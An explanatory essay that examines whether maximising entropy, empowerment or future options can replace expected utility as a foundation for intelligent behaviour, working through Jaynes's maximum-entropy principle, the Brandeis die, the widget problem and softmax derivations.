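# Whether maximising future options or entropy can ground intelligent behaviour in place of utility

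## What it would mean to replace utility with entropy

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. In its standard account, a rational agent takes the act with the highest average utility, where utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. Since 2005, researchers in robotics, physics and neuroscience have proposed that intelligent behaviour can come instead from maximising a quantity defined without reference to any particular goal. Candidates include the variety of futures open to an agent, the variety of its actions, and how much those actions control what happens later. Most of these quantities are entropies, which measure how spread out a probability distribution is, or differences between entropies.

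### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that $A$ leads to it:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the expected utility formula to a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker gives a utility of 5 to being dry but encumbered, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to being dry with free hands. Carrying the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep their order, but leaving the umbrella at home would score 4.4 against 4 for carrying it. Being dry but encumbered would then be a third of the way from the worst outcome to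 the best, rather than halfway, which is too low to beat a 40 per cent chance of the best.

So a utility function contains more information than a ranking, and the extra information needs a source. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, begins the history with Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble at its average payoff in money. Under that rule, a person should pay any finite sum for a lottery with an infinite average payoff, and could reasonably bet their last dollar on an even chance of getting two dollars. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the logarithm of total wealth, using the same function for everyone. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to derive each person's own utility function from that person's preferences.

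They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and put four conditions (axioms) on them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: an agent who prefers L to M also prefers a given chance of L to the same chance of M, when an identical third lottery fills up the remaining probability in both.

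Any agent who meets all four axioms has a utility function, and prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The proof constructs this function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance $p$ of the best outcome and the worst otherwise. The walker with the first set of numbers would accept an even gamble in exchange for the encumbered walk, and the walker with the second set would accept a one-in-three gamble. A preference for entropy as such conflicts with the independence axiom, because the entropy of a mixture is not the average of the entropies of its components.

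The proof does not depend on using 0 and 1 as the endpoints. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes none of the agent's choices, so Buchak denies that the zero point is a real fact about the agent. Entropy, by contrast, has a true zero, reached when one result is certain, and its unit is fixed once the base of the logarithm is chosen.

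Philosophers disagree about what a utility function is, which affects what it could mean to replace one. Buchak separates psychological realists, who think utility corresponds to something in the mind, such as strength of desire, from formalists, who think it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. To a formalist, an animal that reliably seeks out open-ended situations has a utility function that ranks those situations high, unless its preferences violate an axiom of expected utility theory. A realist can question whether the animal has a utility function at all, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, several philosophers have pointed out that an agent can choose as if it maximised expected utility without having such a function.

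### Why some researchers want to do without it

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv open *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* by objecting that somebody has to design a utility function for each new case and then tweak it. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards that an expert defines for each task. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards come only when the player finds an object or reaches the exit of a room, so a program that tries moves at random may never receive one and learns nothing. Designers commonly add intermediate rewards by hand, but these often cause unexpected errors, and writing a good one can be as hard as solving the task. For example, to reward a robot for real progress towards its target, the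 designer must be able to compute the shortest path, which already solves the navigation problem.

Even when a reward is easy to compute, the choice of reward can be arbitrary. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, whose designer might reward the weight of the dust, its volume, the machine's energy efficiency, or some blend of these.

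Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also appeal to animals and infants. Newborns move their limbs without intending to, and infants of seven to twelve months babble with their voices and hands for no visible reward. The researchers add that few people would agree that the sole goal of living things is to maximise money or food. That counts against reward functions with narrow contents, but expected utility theory lets an agent prefer anything, including novelty or someone else's welfare. Future reward could also explain the babbling, since exploration may lead to larger rewards later, an explanation the researchers report from earlier work. Infant behaviour is a reason to look for a better theory of motivation, but it leaves open whether that theory must drop utility.

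Another argument starts from the limits of what an organism can work out. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in the house, without comparing whole lives with and without the corkscrew. Salge and colleagues suppose that people use a proxy, a rough sense that being prepared is good. Pain is another evolved proxy. An animal that touches fire pulls away because it feels pain, without estimating its risk of death. Natural selection gives feedback too sparsely to tune behaviour for every situation, so a general-purpose proxy for having options might help an organism in circumstances its ancestors never met. Salge and colleagues still call what they are looking for a utility function, but one that an agent can compute from its local surroundings and that does not depend on a task.

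### Entropy, information, decision processes and policies

Entropy, in Claude Shannon's sense, is the average uncertainty about a random variable $X$ before anyone observes it:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. Natural logarithms give nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. For a given number of possible results, entropy is highest when all are equally likely. The formula does not take into account how good or bad the results are.

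Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y|X)$$

Here $H(Y|X)$ is the entropy left in $Y$ once $X$ is known. Suppose someone sets a lamp's switch on or off at random. If the lamp always matches the switch, the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, the mutual information falls to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers regardless of the switch, the mutual information is zero, no matter how much the lamp flickers.

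A Markov decision process models an agent in a world using states, actions and transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$. The next state $s'$ depends only on the present state $s$ and action $a$. For example, a robot on square 3 of a corridor that chooses "right" might reach square 4 with probability 0.9 and stay put with probability 0.1. The usual version, which Aubret and colleagues set out, also has a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts for 8.1 now.

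A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A robot that goes right 75% of the time and left 25% of the time follows a policy with an entropy of 0.81 bits.

Any such model therefore has two sources of entropy: the agent's choice of action, $H(A|s)$, and the unpredictability of the world once the agent has acted, $H(S'|s,a)$. Either can be high while the other is low, as when an agent varies its choices in a perfectly predictable world. Much of the disagreement between the proposals is about which source should count, and whether randomness in the world should count for or against the agent.

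### Descriptive, normative and engineering claims

"Intelligent agents maximise their options" can be a claim about nature, about rationality or about machines, and each calls for its own evidence.

The descriptive claim is that organisms do behave this way. Salge and colleagues make this claim about empowerment, the measure of control that Klyubin and colleagues introduced. They hypothesise that, in the absence of specific goals, evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment. They explicitly stop short of claiming that organisms compute it in their nervous systems. They also hypothesise that adaptation tends to raise the empowerment of organisms over the generations, which could be true even if no individual animal ever sought empowerment. They suggest testing this by evolving simulated organisms for some other objective and seeing whether their empowerment still rises.

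The engineering claim is that a designer can build useful machines that are motivated by entropy or future options. Salge and colleagues argue that maximising empowerment produces behaviour that helps with a range of goals the designer has not yet specified. They acknowledge that a machine that maximises empowerment will not go to the state a person wants it to reach if that state offers few options.

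The most demanding claim is the normative one, that a rational agent ought to maximise entropy or options and makes a mistake if it sacrifices them for something else. None of the three hypotheses of Salge and colleagues amounts to this claim. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues do describe the search for resources as rational, but only as a means to an end, in that an agent that aims to keep moving has reason to fetch food.

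Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. Expected utility theory has often wrongly predicted what people choose, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not settle how people should decide. Similarly, the success of a simulated robot that keeps its balance by maximising its options is not evidence that a person who gives up many possible careers for a vocation has chosen badly.

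### Replacing utility and supplementing it

A good deal of machine learning already uses entropy alongside reward. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the program maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its policy random. Reward still drives the behaviour, and the bonus mainly helps the program learn. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present their proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, as a break with that work because it has no external reward term. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this change as an inversion of the traditional picture, in which curiosity evolved to serve reward. Under maximum occupancy, rewarding states matter because they let the agent keep exploring.

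Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues count a reward as extrinsic if it depends on neither the agent's policy nor the world's transition probabilities, and as intrinsic if it depends on either. A reward of ten points for reaching a square is extrinsic. A reward for taking an action that the agent's own policy makes improbable is intrinsic, because it changes as the policy changes. Their agent still adds up discounted returns and picks the policy with the highest expected total, as a reward-seeking agent does, so only the quantity it maximises is new.

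Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, is harder to classify because its agents seek information about their surroundings but also need prior preferences, a distribution over the states they would like to be in. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) tried to give such an agent as little preference as they could in a small simulated world with two food sources. They made every state equally preferred except running out of energy, which they gave a low probability. That exception partly serves as a utility function. They gave their maximum occupancy agent no preferences, though they built the world so that an agent without energy cannot move.

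The proposals differ in what they measure:

- Causal path entropy, which Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed in 2013, is the entropy of the paths a system could follow from its present state over a fixed time.
- Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry into its later observations or states.
- The maximum occupancy principle has agents maximise the discounted entropy of their future actions and state changes.
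- Expected free energy, which agents minimise in active inference, combines preferred observations with information gain.
- Utility plus entropy, with a "temperature" that sets the exchange rate between them, is the supplementing option, and it leads to choices that are partly random.

Much of this work borrows from Edwin Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle, a rule for beliefs that selects the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits the known facts.

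### The three-room example

A small invented example compares these quantities on equal terms. An agent chooses one of three rooms, then takes one action inside it, which leads to an end state and ends the episode. The rooms have thirteen distinct end states in total. Room C has only one, and the agent gives it a utility of 10 and the other twelve a utility of 0.

| Room | Actions | Result of each action | Expected utility |
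|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Its own end state, for certain | 0 |
| B | 4 | One of eight end states, each with probability 1/8 | 0 |
| C | 1 | The same single end state, for certain | 10 |

In room A every action has an expected utility of 1 × 0 = 0, so every policy does too. In room B the expected utility of each action is eight terms of 1/8 × 0, which sum to 0. In room C it is 1 × 10 = 10. An agent that maximises expected utility goes to C and has no preference between A and B. Replacing the utilities 10 and 0 with 1 and 0, or with 110 and 100, would lead to the same choices.

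Room A offers four choices and complete control over the result. Room B also offers four choices and has twice as many possible results, but the agent's choice doesn't affect which one occurs. Neither the control in A nor the variety in B adds to expected utility. Adding a hundred actions to room A would leave its expected utility at 0 unless one of them led to something the agent preferred to the results already available.

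## Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle

In 1957 the American physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for turning incomplete information into probabilities. Among all the distributions that fit what a person knows, the person should adopt the one with the highest entropy. *Honesty in Inference*, American Scientist's review of his posthumous book, explains that the rule is appealing because a distribution with less uncertainty would imply more than the person knows. Jaynes first applied the rule to statistical mechanics, which predicts the behaviour of gases and other bulk matter from averages over huge numbers of microscopic arrangements. He found that the field's standard formulas follow from treating it as inference from a few measured averages.

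In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) argued that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, whereas the statistician Leonard Savage held that they could reasonably disagree. Jaynes's rule requires what he called testable information, meaning that anyone can check whether a proposed distribution agrees with it. "The average is 4.5" is testable, but a report that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100 is not.

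### Deriving the exponential form

Suppose a quantity has possible values $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and all a person knows is that some function of it, $f$, has the average $F$. Writing $f_i$ for $f(x_i)$, the task is to choose probabilities $p_i$ that maximise $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ while summing to 1 and satisfying $\sum_i p_i f_i=F$. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each condition to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown constant:

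$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i+\alpha\Big(\sum_i p_i-1\Big)+\lambda\Big(\sum_i p_i f_i-F\Big)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ is zero:

$$-\ln p_i-1+\alpha+\lambda f_i=0$$

So $p_i=e^{\alpha-1}e^{\lambda f_i}$. The first factor is the same for every value, and the probabilities must sum to 1, which gives

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\lambda f_i}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_j e^{\lambda f_j}$$

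The remaining constant $\lambda$ takes the value that makes the average equal $F$, or equivalently makes $d\ln Z/d\lambda$ equal $F$. Entropy is a strictly concave function of the probabilities, so there is only one maximum. Each further known average adds another term to the exponent, with its own multiplier. With no known average, the exponent is zero and every value is equally probable.

When $f$ is energy, this is the Boltzmann distribution of physics, in which a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy. Softmax choice uses the same exponential form, with utility in place of $f$.

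### The die that averages 4.5

The standard illustration is a die puzzle that Jaynes used in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. He invented it as a simple example of the procedure (van Enk, 2014, *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*). Someone has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. The task is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss.

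Here $f_i$ is the number of spots, so $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda i}$. The average is 4.5 when $\lambda$ is about 0.371. Each face is then 1.45 times as probable as the face one spot lower, and the probabilities of one to six spots are about 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

Many other distributions have the same average. A die that never showed one or two, and showed the other four faces equally often, would also average 4.5. Its entropy would be 2 bits, against 2.33 for the maximum-entropy answer and 2.58 for a fair die. Anyone adopting that distribution would have to believe that ones and twos never come up, and the reported average gives no reason to think so.

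Counting gives a second argument for the answer. Among sequences of 1,000 tosses that average 4.5, those with roughly the maximum-entropy frequencies outnumber those with 250 each of threes, fours, fives and sixes by a factor of more than $10^{90}$. Jaynes called this link between his probabilities and frequencies the correspondence property. It helps explain why the method works so well in physics, where there are so many particles that almost every arrangement consistent with the data gives the same bulk behaviour. Jaynes warned that the method makes reliable predictions only about quantities for which the resulting distribution has a sharp peak. The die's distribution has no such peak, so the method cannot reliably predict the next toss.

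### Is it a good rule for beliefs?

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson gave a different kind of justification. They asked which procedures for revising a distribution in the light of new averages would give consistent answers when someone could solve the same problem in more than one way. They imposed four axioms:

- Uniqueness: the procedure gives one answer.
- Invariance: changing the coordinates that describe the problem does not change the answer.
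- System independence: given separate information about two independent systems, such as a die and a coin, treating them together gives the same answer as treating them apart.
- Subset independence: information about how probability divides among the faces one, two and three does not change the relative probabilities of four, five and six.

Shore and Johnson concluded that, among procedures that optimise some function of the distribution, only one satisfies the axioms. That procedure is to choose, from the distributions that fit the new information, the one with the lowest relative entropy (a measure of divergence) from the old distribution. This is equivalent to maximising entropy if the old distribution gives every state the same probability, though which distribution counts as uniform depends on how one divides up the states. Jos Uffink objected in 1995 that the system-independence axiom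 is stronger than consistency requires, and that a weaker version would also allow a family of other entropies.

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a more damaging objection, that the principle can conflict with Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for learning from evidence. The six-sided die shows the problem. Before a person hears any average, the principle gives each face a probability of 1/6, so three and four together have 1/3. If the person then hears that the average is 4.5, their combined probability falls to 0.114 + 0.165 = 0.28. It also falls below 1/3 for any other average except exactly 3.5.

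But a Bayesian's present probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities she might have after hearing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of evidence is. None of those probabilities exceeds 1/3, so their average can equal 1/3 only if all the weight is on the case where the probability is 1/3. She must therefore already be certain that the report will be 3.5, and nobody is entitled to that certainty about an unfamiliar die before hearing the report.

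Teddy Seidenfeld extended the objection in 1986. He found that maximum entropy agrees with Bayesian updating from a uniform prior when the new information is only that some event has occurred, but not when it is a more general average. He also showed that no Bayesian who thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant could arrive at Jaynes's predictions for the die.

Jaynes replied that a constraint such as "the mean of the distribution is 4.5" describes a probability distribution, and that his critics were wrong to treat it like an event that could happen when someone tosses a die. In his view, the constraint has no prior probability, so Bayes' theorem cannot take it as evidence. Maximum entropy sets up the distribution, and Bayes' theorem then updates it on the data. In an example from *Prior Probabilities*, X-ray experiments have fixed the average of a function of an impurity atom's position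 in a crystal at 0.3. Jaynes maximises entropy under that constraint to get a prior over the atom's possible sites, then uses Bayes' theorem to update it on how many neutrons the crystal reflects.

The reply succeeds if the constraint is a fact about what the person should believe. It is less convincing for the die, where the 4.5 came from actual tosses and a person could have asked beforehand how likely that result was. Jaynes's rule gives the same six probabilities whether the average came from ten tosses or ten million, though ten tosses of a fair die could average 4.5 by luck. The counting argument does not resolve this problem either. Someone who considered every sequence of tosses equally probable would still give each face 1/6 on toss 1,001, because in that model earlier tosses carry no information about later ones. A commenter on the online essay *the zen of maxent as a generalization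 of bayes updates* makes the same point with the "poorly informed robot" from Jaynes's book, which never changes its probabilities however many results it sees.

Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, applied Bayesian methods to the die problem and reported answers radically different from Jaynes's. The size of the difference depends on the prior. For a three-sided die that averages 2.5, with every set of probabilities equally plausible beforehand, Bayesian averaging gives probabilities of 0.125, 0.250 and 0.625, while maximum entropy gives 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. These results are close, but the two methods solve different problems. Maximum entropy is best seen as a way to choose a starting distribution when only testable constraints are available, and as a poor substitute for Bayes' theorem when there are observations to learn from.

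### Probabilities and losses in the widget factory

Jaynes set out his views on decisions in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, which appeared in 2003, five years after he died. *An Adaption of the Jaynes Decision Algorithm* (2007) lists his procedure in six steps. The decision-maker:

1. lists the possible states of nature;
2. assigns them the prior probabilities that maximise entropy, given the prior information;
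3. updates these by Bayes' theorem if there is further evidence;
4. lists the possible decisions;
5. specifies a loss function, which gives the cost of each decision in each state and so expresses what the decision-maker wants to accomplish;
6. takes the decision with the lowest expected loss.

Only step 2 uses entropy. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so the last step is ordinary expected utility theory.

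Jaynes's widget problem shows how the steps fit together. Mr A runs a factory that promises delivery within a day. Each morning he must choose one colour for the day's run of 200 widgets. He has 100 red, 150 yellow and 50 green in stock. If he knew only this, the sensible choice would be green, the colour in shortest supply. Then he learns that daily orders average 50 red, 100 yellow and 10 green.

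For each colour, the maximum-entropy distribution over the number ordered, $n$, is proportional to $e^{-\lambda n}$, with $\lambda$ chosen to match the average. Small orders are the most probable, with a long tail of large ones. The loss is the number of widgets ordered that the factory cannot deliver. For a colour with mean demand $\mu$ and available stock $S$, the expected shortfall is $\mu\left(\frac{\mu}{\mu+1}\right)^{S}$. Today's run adds 200 to the stock of whichever colour he paints.

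| Mr A paints | Red shortfall | Yellow shortfall | Green shortfall | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.1 | 22.5 | 0.1 | 22.7 |
| Yellow | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Green | 6.9 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 29.4 |

He should now paint yellow. He then learns that individual orders average 75 widgets for red, 10 for yellow and 20 for green. Yellow demand therefore comes from about ten small orders a day, which rarely add up to much more than 150. Red averages fewer than one order a day, but a single order could exhaust the stock. He should therefore switch to red, although the average demand for each colour has not changed.

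In *The Widget Problem Revisited*, Myron Tribus and Fitts used the problem to illustrate decisions that people can make accurately by intuition but would struggle to justify without the principle. The justification also needs the loss function. If the loss from failing to deliver a green widget were a thousand times the loss for any other widget, the expected loss from painting yellow at the second stage would rise to about 95, while the expected loss from painting green would stay at 29.4. Mr A should then paint green, even though his beliefs about demand would be the same. His choice of colour has no effect on the entropy of the day's orders, so he could not have decided what to paint from entropy alone.

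Jaynes admitted that he had no theory of where the loss function comes from. He observed that statisticians argued at length about the arbitrariness of priors, for which he could offer several principles, while nobody had a general principle for assigning losses. Even a purely commercial decision depends on how much a sum of money is worth to the person deciding. Probability theory alone cannot determine when an inspector should stop testing a batch of goods and accept it, because that depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of another test.

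*We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions* reproduces a passage in which Jaynes wrote that people with similar priors get along, while people with similar loss functions tend to come into conflict because they want the same things. The second claim is plausible for food or land, where one person's gain is another's loss, but two people who both want a disease cured have no reason to fight over it. Either way, Jaynes treated losses as facts about what people want, which the decision-maker has to supply.

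### Deriving the principle from a decision problem

Jaynes maximised entropy first and then applied decision theory. The maximum-entropy principle can also be derived from a decision problem. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) develop this idea in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, and trace it back at least to work by Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

A forecaster must announce a probability distribution $q$ over the faces of the die. The die then lands on a face $x$, and the forecaster incurs a loss of $-\log q(x)$. This logarithmic loss is small if the forecast gave the face a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution has a mean of 4.5, and wants to minimise the worst-case expected loss.

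In this game, the expected loss of the maximum-entropy forecast $p^*$ depends only on the average number of spots. The forecast's probabilities are exponential in the number of spots, so its logarithmic loss falls by the same amount with each extra spot, from 4.20 bits for a one to 1.52 bits for a six. The expected loss is therefore 2.33 bits for every distribution that averages 4.5, including an equal mix of fours and fives and an equal mix of threes and sixes.

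Any other forecast has an expected loss above 2.33 bits when $p^*$ is the true distribution, because only the true probabilities minimise expected logarithmic loss. So $p^*$ has the lowest worst-case loss. It also has the highest entropy of any distribution with that average. The entropy of a distribution $P$ is the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve when $P$ is true, and announcing $p^*$ achieves 2.33 bits whichever distribution with that average is true, so none of them can have an entropy above 2.33 bits.

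This makes maximum entropy a sensible policy for a cautious forecaster whose loss is logarithmic. Grünwald and Dawid give two examples of such a loss. One is designing a code, where the loss is the length of the message. The other is Kelly gambling, where a gambler repeatedly divides their wealth among the possible outcomes to make it grow as fast as possible over the long run.

With other losses, the answer changes. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under broad conditions, each loss function has its own generalised entropy, and that maximising this entropy leads to the best worst-case decision for that loss. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecast by the squared differences between its probabilities and what happened. Its generalised entropy is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. For a die that averages 4.5, maximising it gives these probabilities, next to those from Shannon's entropy:

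| Face | Logarithmic loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.310 |

In this derivation, Shannon's entropy is the right quantity to maximise only if we first choose logarithmic loss, which is a choice about what matters. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the principle can replace utility, because the entropy here is derived from the utility. A defender could appeal instead to Shore and Johnson's axioms, which don't mention losses, but those axioms cover only how to revise beliefs.

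Grünwald and Dawid are neutral on whether anyone should adopt the principle. They note that guarding against the worst case has its own problems, and that the conflict with Bayesian updating remains in their generalised version. They also assume that the forecaster's choice does not affect Nature's, just as a forecast of the die does not affect the roll. This assumption does not suit an agent that acts to keep its future open, because such an agent is trying to change what happens.

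### From beliefs about the future to choices between futures

By 1980 Jaynes had extended the principle to processes that unfold over time by applying it to whole paths. He called the entropy of a distribution over paths its calibre. Among the path distributions that fit the known averages, the principle of maximum calibre selects the one with the highest entropy, and the solution has the familiar exponential form.

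Suppose a molecule has two shapes and may switch between them at each of three moments, which makes eight possible paths. An experimenter knows only that the number of switches averages 0.6. Maximum calibre gives a path with $k$ switches a weight of $e^{\lambda k}$, with $\lambda$ about −1.39. Under the resulting distribution, the molecule switches with probability 0.2 at each moment, independently of earlier switches. The path with no switches has a probability of 0.512, and the path with three has 0.008. The entropy over paths is 2.17 bits, less than the 3 bits for eight equally probable paths, because an average of 0.6 switches rules out equal probabilities.

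Maximum calibre uses the same measure as causal path entropy, but the experimenter uses it to predict the molecule's behaviour. Nothing in the calculation implies that the molecule seeks varied paths or that it would be better if it did. Getting from this prediction to a rule for action takes two further steps.

One addition to Jaynes's six steps is to let the probabilities depend on the act, so that each act $a$ the agent could take has its own forecast $p_a$ of what would follow. In Jaynes's steps, the decision-maker settles the probabilities of the states before listing the decisions. The addition is uncontroversial, and the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process already depend on the act in this way.

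The other is to rank the acts by the entropy of their forecasts and choose

$$a^*=\arg\max_a H(p_a)$$

Using the maximum-entropy principle to justify seeking a higher-entropy future requires the premise that such a future is better for the agent, or at least that the agent has reason to bring one about. The principle does not imply that premise. Suppose a gambler can toss either a fair die or a loaded die that averages 4.5. The principle gives a forecast for each, with entropies of 2.58 and 2.33 bits, and both forecasts are equally correct applications of it. A gambler who wins on sixes should toss the loaded die. Choosing the fair die because its forecast has more entropy would mean valuing unpredictability for its own sake, or for some further purpose that the gambler would have to explain.

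The same gap appears in the three-room example. A person who knows only that an action in room B leads to one of eight end states should give each a probability of 1/8, for an entropy of 3 bits. These probabilities describe what to expect in room B, but they give no reason to enter it or to prefer it to room C, which has a utility of 10.

Information also plays opposite roles in the two uses of entropy. Someone following Jaynes spreads probability widely because they lack information, and narrows the distribution when they get more. The facts limit how much entropy the distribution can have, and changing one's beliefs does not change those facts. An agent that maximises the entropy of its future, however, can change the facts. It could replace the loaded die with a fair one, or destroy a thermostat that keeps the room at a steady temperature. Jaynes's argument for admitting what one does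 not know is no reason to make the future less predictable.

The missing premise would belong in the loss function, step 5 of Jaynes's scheme, which he left to the decision-maker. Setting the loss equal to $-H(p_a)$ would be a decision about what to value, and would need its own defence. A more promising defence is that an agent unsure of its future goals should keep many outcomes within reach. That argument still depends on utility, because it judges each outcome by how well it serves some goal and treats open futures as useful to an agent with goals.

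*An adaption of the Jaynes decision algorithm* also finds that Jaynes's scheme stops short of action, though for a different reason. It separates decisions in which people adapt to the world from decisions in which they change the world to suit themselves, and claims that Jaynes covered only the first kind. That is slightly overstated, since Mr A does change what is in his warehouse, and the loss function accounts for it. The paper adds a step for decisions that change the environment, which are guided by what the person wants.

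## Adding entropy to utility

An agent can keep its utility function and add an entropy term, so that it maximises expected utility plus $T$ times the entropy of its choice of action, where $T$ is the temperature. It then chooses by softmax, taking each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's expected utility divided by $T$. This uses Jaynes's exponential form as a rule for acting.

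### Deriving softmax choice

Suppose action $a$ has expected utility $U(a)$ and the agent takes it with probability $p(a)$. The agent chooses these probabilities to maximise

$$J(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-T\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add that condition with a multiplier $\mu$ and set the derivative with respect to each $p(a)$ to zero:

$$U(a)-T\ln p(a)-T+\mu=0$$

Solving for $p(a)$ gives

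$$p(a)=\frac{e^{U(a)/T}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{b}e^{U(b)/T}$$

Substituting these probabilities back into $J$ gives its maximum, $T\ln Z$, the "soft value" of the choice.

The walker with the umbrella had expected utilities of 5 for carrying it and 4 for leaving it at home. The walker almost always carries it at $T=0.1$, 73% of the time at $T=1$, and 52% of the time at $T=10$. Softmax choice approaches ordinary expected utility maximisation as $T$ approaches zero, and uniformly random choice as $T$ grows without limit.

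Multiplying all utilities by ten does not change an expected utility maximiser's choices, but it would raise the softmax walker's probability from 73% to over 99.99% unless $T$ also rose tenfold. A temperature therefore specifies how strong the agent's preferences are compared with its taste for randomness, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not.

### The three rooms with an entropy bonus

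In room A each of the four actions has a utility of 0, so $Z=4$ and the soft value is $T\ln 4$, or about $1.39T$. Room C has one action and no entropy, so its value is 10 at every temperature. Room A overtakes it when $T$ exceeds $10/\ln 4$, about 7.2. If the agent also chooses between rooms by softmax, using their soft values, it behaves as follows:

| Temperature | Soft value of A | Soft value of C | Probability of entering C |
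|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 10 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 7.2 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 27.7 | 10 | 0.17 |

Room B has the same soft value as room A, because the bonus depends only on the randomness of the agent's own choice. If the designer rewarded the entropy of the end state instead, room B would be worth $T\ln 8$ and would overtake room C at a temperature of about 4.8.

Adding 100 to both utilities, 10 and 0, leaves the threshold at 7.2, but dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.72. A fifth button in room A that did exactly what the fourth does would raise the room's value to $T\ln 5$, although the agent could achieve nothing new with it.

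### Measuring from a default policy

Another version charges the agent for departing from a default policy $p_0$, which might represent habit or what the agent would do without thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the objective as

$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-T\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the relative entropy of the new policy from the default. The best policy is $p(a)\propto p_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/T}$, and its value is $T\ln\sum_a p_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/T}$. At a very high temperature the agent follows the default, and the value falls to the default's average utility.

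If the default gives $n$ actions equal probability, the relative entropy is $\ln n$ minus the policy's entropy. The two versions therefore lead to identical choices within a room, but not between rooms, because the default version subtracts $T\ln n$ from each room's value. This removes the whole bonus for having options, so room A is worth $T\ln(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ at every temperature and the agent always favours room C.

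The preference for options returns if the default is uniform over all nine combinations of room and action. Room A then starts with four times the probability of room C, and the agent's choices match the table again. Whether an agent of this kind values options therefore depends on a default policy that somebody has to specify.

### Axioms linking utility and information

In an earlier paper, Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, tried to derive the entropy term from three requirements on utility:

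- It gives every event a real number, conditional on any other event.
- It is additive, up to a constant. The utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of the coffee plus the utility of the croissant given the coffee.
- More probable events have higher utility.

The probabilities of joint events multiply while their utilities add, and the only increasing functions that turn products into sums are logarithms, so $U=\alpha\log P+\beta$ for some positive $\alpha$. Solving for $P$ gives softmax probabilities with temperature $\alpha$. These probabilities maximise expected utility plus $\alpha$ times entropy, a sum that Ortega and Braun call "free utility".

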